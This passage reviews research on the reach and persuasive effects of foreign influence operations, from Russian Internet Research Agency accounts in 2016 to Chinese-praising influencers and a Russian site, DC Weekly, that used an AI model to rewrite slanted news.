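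Operators reacted to the exposure by posting 13.1 per cent less from accounts whose claimed locations were contradicted. Their readers apparently didn't react, as reposts and replies per post changed by −1.2 per cent, with an interval from −6.7 to +4.6 per cent. A loss of more than about 7 per cent is therefore unlikely.

Readers may still have cared about nationality. X shows an account's location on its profile page, not beside each post, so many people who shared a post probably never saw it. Existing followers may also have kept engaging out of habit. Some of the accounts may have belonged to Americans who had moved abroad or whose software disguised their location. Posting fell by 29 per cent among accounts based in Africa and 24 per cent among those in Asia, but hardly at all among those in Europe, where it is more plausible that an American had really moved.

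Before the change, the accounts with false locations posted more scams and more about cryptocurrency than the others, but leaned no further left or right. Many of these identities therefore probably weren't political tools.

### Exposure and opinions during the 2016 election

The Senate committee's reports counted 77 million engagements with the agency's content on Facebook, 187 million on Instagram and 73 million on Twitter. To find out whether the content changed anyone's mind, researchers need a record of what people saw and those same people's opinions before and after they saw it.

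*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis et al., 2023) combines survey answers and Twitter data for 1,496 Americans. YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and just before the November election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts from the Russian accounts. They couldn't tell which tweets a person had read, so "exposure" means that a post could have appeared in someone's feed.

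An estimated 32 million Americans were exposed in this sense, but very unevenly. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Even in the last month of the campaign, the typical respondent was exposed to no Russian posts in a given week. The average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

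People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Most of these Republicans presumably already intended to vote for Donald Trump. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary people, so readers often saw a persona's post because someone they followed had shared it. In those cases, readers had both a fake persona and a real person to judge.

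Eady and colleagues tested whether people with more exposure changed their general ideology or their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall, and whether they came to see the candidates as further apart. The estimates averaged about 0.05 SD for respondents' own positions and 0.06 SD for perceived polarisation. Two coefficients were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated more polarisation.

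The researchers could also reject any relationship larger than 0.2 SD for 17 of the 18 outcomes. That excludes a dramatic change, but 0.2 SD is twice the effect of a canvasser's whole visit in the doorstep experiments. The posts could have been as persuasive as a canvasser without the study detecting it, and the study couldn't have detected a match effect that made up only part of their influence.

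The estimate for votes is more precise. Compared with no exposure, the Russian posts were associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. At the top of that range, roughly eight more Twitter users per thousand would have switched from Clinton to Trump than from Trump to Clinton. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, but only about 21 per cent of adults used Twitter. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, the national margin would have moved by about 0.3 points, less than half of Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points).

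This calculation counts only effects on Twitter users through Twitter. It also depends on the model, because people were not randomly assigned to see the Russian posts. The researchers compared each person's later views with their earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between people. It does not rule out that people whose views were already changing started to follow different accounts.

These estimates mainly describe a different persona type from the one with the most engagement per tweet. The 15 or so heavily exposed respondents dominate the results, and exposure was concentrated among Republicans. A common concern is that the agency's Black-presenting accounts were meant to discourage Black Americans from voting for Clinton or from voting at all. A sample of this size would contain perhaps 180 Black respondents, most of them with little or no exposure, so the study could have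 missed a substantial effect on that group.

### A second survey, in late 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied interaction with the agency's accounts rather than just exposure to their posts. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, twice in late 2017, a month apart. About 19 per cent had interacted with the accounts at some point. The study defined interaction broadly, to include liking or retweeting a fake account's post, following such an account, or seeing a friend mention one.

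The researchers measured six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
- their ideology on a seven-point scale
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts leaned their way

None changed significantly among people who interacted with the Russian accounts.

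The main comparison, however, included only 44 people who first interacted with the accounts between the surveys, against 1,106 who didn't. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 SD or more, or about 0.26 SD if people's earlier answers predict their later ones very well. Political messages usually have much smaller effects. Bail and colleagues then used older survey answers to extend the period to more than two years, which raised the number of people who interacted to 213, but only one of the six outcomes, ideology, was available for the whole period. They again found no significant effect, even among people who had interacted three times or more. The longer comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 SD before adjusting for earlier answers.

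The data on who interacted are more informative than the null results. The strongest predictor of interaction was following mostly political accounts on one's own side, and the second strongest was interest in politics. These people tend to have firm views already, and a persona that agrees with them has little to persuade them of. On average, interactions with the agency's accounts made up 0.1 per cent of these users' likes, mentions and retweets.

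By late 2017, Twitter had also suspended many of the agency's accounts, and the number active each day had fallen from roughly 300 to 100. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the election year. It also excluded independents, who might have been easier to persuade.

Neither research team rules out indirect effects. Observers may have overestimated the operation's power, and Eady and colleagues suggest that its greatest success may have been convincing Americans that it had worked. A survey of people who saw the posts can't measure this effect, because people who never used Twitter could come to distrust the election by reading news about the operation.

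### Russian holidays and betting odds

The main evidence of a larger effect is indirect. Almond and colleagues noticed that the agency's staff took time off on Russian public holidays that Americans don't observe, and its accounts posted about 35 per cent fewer English-language tweets on those days. If the tweets helped Trump, his prospects should have dipped then.

On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the implied probability of a Republican victory was 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays, with a standard error of about 0.3, and the Democratic probability rose correspondingly. A second market showed a similar pattern. Almond and colleagues think removing all the trolling might have moved the odds by around three points, but they decline to treat this as a proper causal estimate because the agency also worked on platforms they couldn't observe.

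The design avoids the problem that politically engaged people choose what they see. But the 2016 analysis rests on 15 Russian holidays. Nevada's Republicans held their caucuses on one of them, 23 February, and several states, including Michigan, held primaries on another, 8 March. A few unrelated events like these could considerably affect the results in such a small sample.

Most people saw hardly any Russian tweets, so it is also unclear how one day with fewer of them could change many voters' minds and then change them back. Bettors might instead have reacted to a slightly different mood on Twitter, in which case the odds measured their guesses about the election more than anyone's intention to vote. Russian holidays had no detectable effect on the general happiness of English-language tweets or on the early odds for 2020.

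### Real influencers who praise China

An experiment can remove most of these doubts by randomly choosing who sees the material. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos by influencers who praise China, some included Chinese state media, and others contained only unrelated entertainment. The influencers are real people, and many of them earn money from their videos.

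Participants who saw the influencers became more favourable towards China and its culture, economy and political system. State media made people less favourable, which the researchers hadn't expected. On TikTok itself, about 10 per cent of the influencers' videos had reached 2.5 million views, against 5 per cent for state media.

Incerti and colleagues attribute the influencers' success to both the messenger and the message. The experiment can't separate the two, since the influencers and the state broadcasters made different videos, and the most effective videos tended to praise China's advanced economy. Participants knew beforehand that they might see Chinese government content, which may have made them more suspicious of the state channels. They also answered the questions straight after watching. The result suggests that covert propaganda can change opinions when people watch it, but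 most Twitter users didn't see the Russian posts. It doesn't show that an invented influencer would do as well as a real one.

### Before and after AI

Researchers have far less access to the audiences of recent, AI-assisted operations. The best evidence on a single operation that adopted AI partway through comes from DC Weekly, a Russian campaign's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, which became obvious when parts of the model's instructions appeared in the published text.

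Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after that date. After it, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects, because the model could rewrite neutral articles from mainstream sources with the slant the operators wanted. In instructions that leaked into the articles, the operators asked for a cynical tone about the US government and a favourable one about Republicans. The researchers can't rule out other changes at the site in the same weeks, such as new staff.

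To test whether publishing more articles made the site less persuasive, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.51). AI therefore let the operators publish more articles without making each one noticeably less convincing.

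The survey doesn't show that more people read the articles, and Wack and colleagues had no traffic data. DC Weekly did help spread a false story that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of Congress. But the operators seem to have produced such stories individually and used the rewritten news mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. The invented journalists appeared in both periods, so the comparison also doesn't measure what they contributed.

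Among ordinary users, AI-assisted posts seem to attract more attention. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compares posts by the same authors and finds more reactions and comments on those that a detector scored as more likely to be AI-written. This removes differences in fame and number of followers, an advantage over comparing one fake account with another. But authors may use AI for the posts they care about most, and the heaviest AI users also asked readers for engagement more often, which an operator could do in any post without a model or a face matched to the audience.
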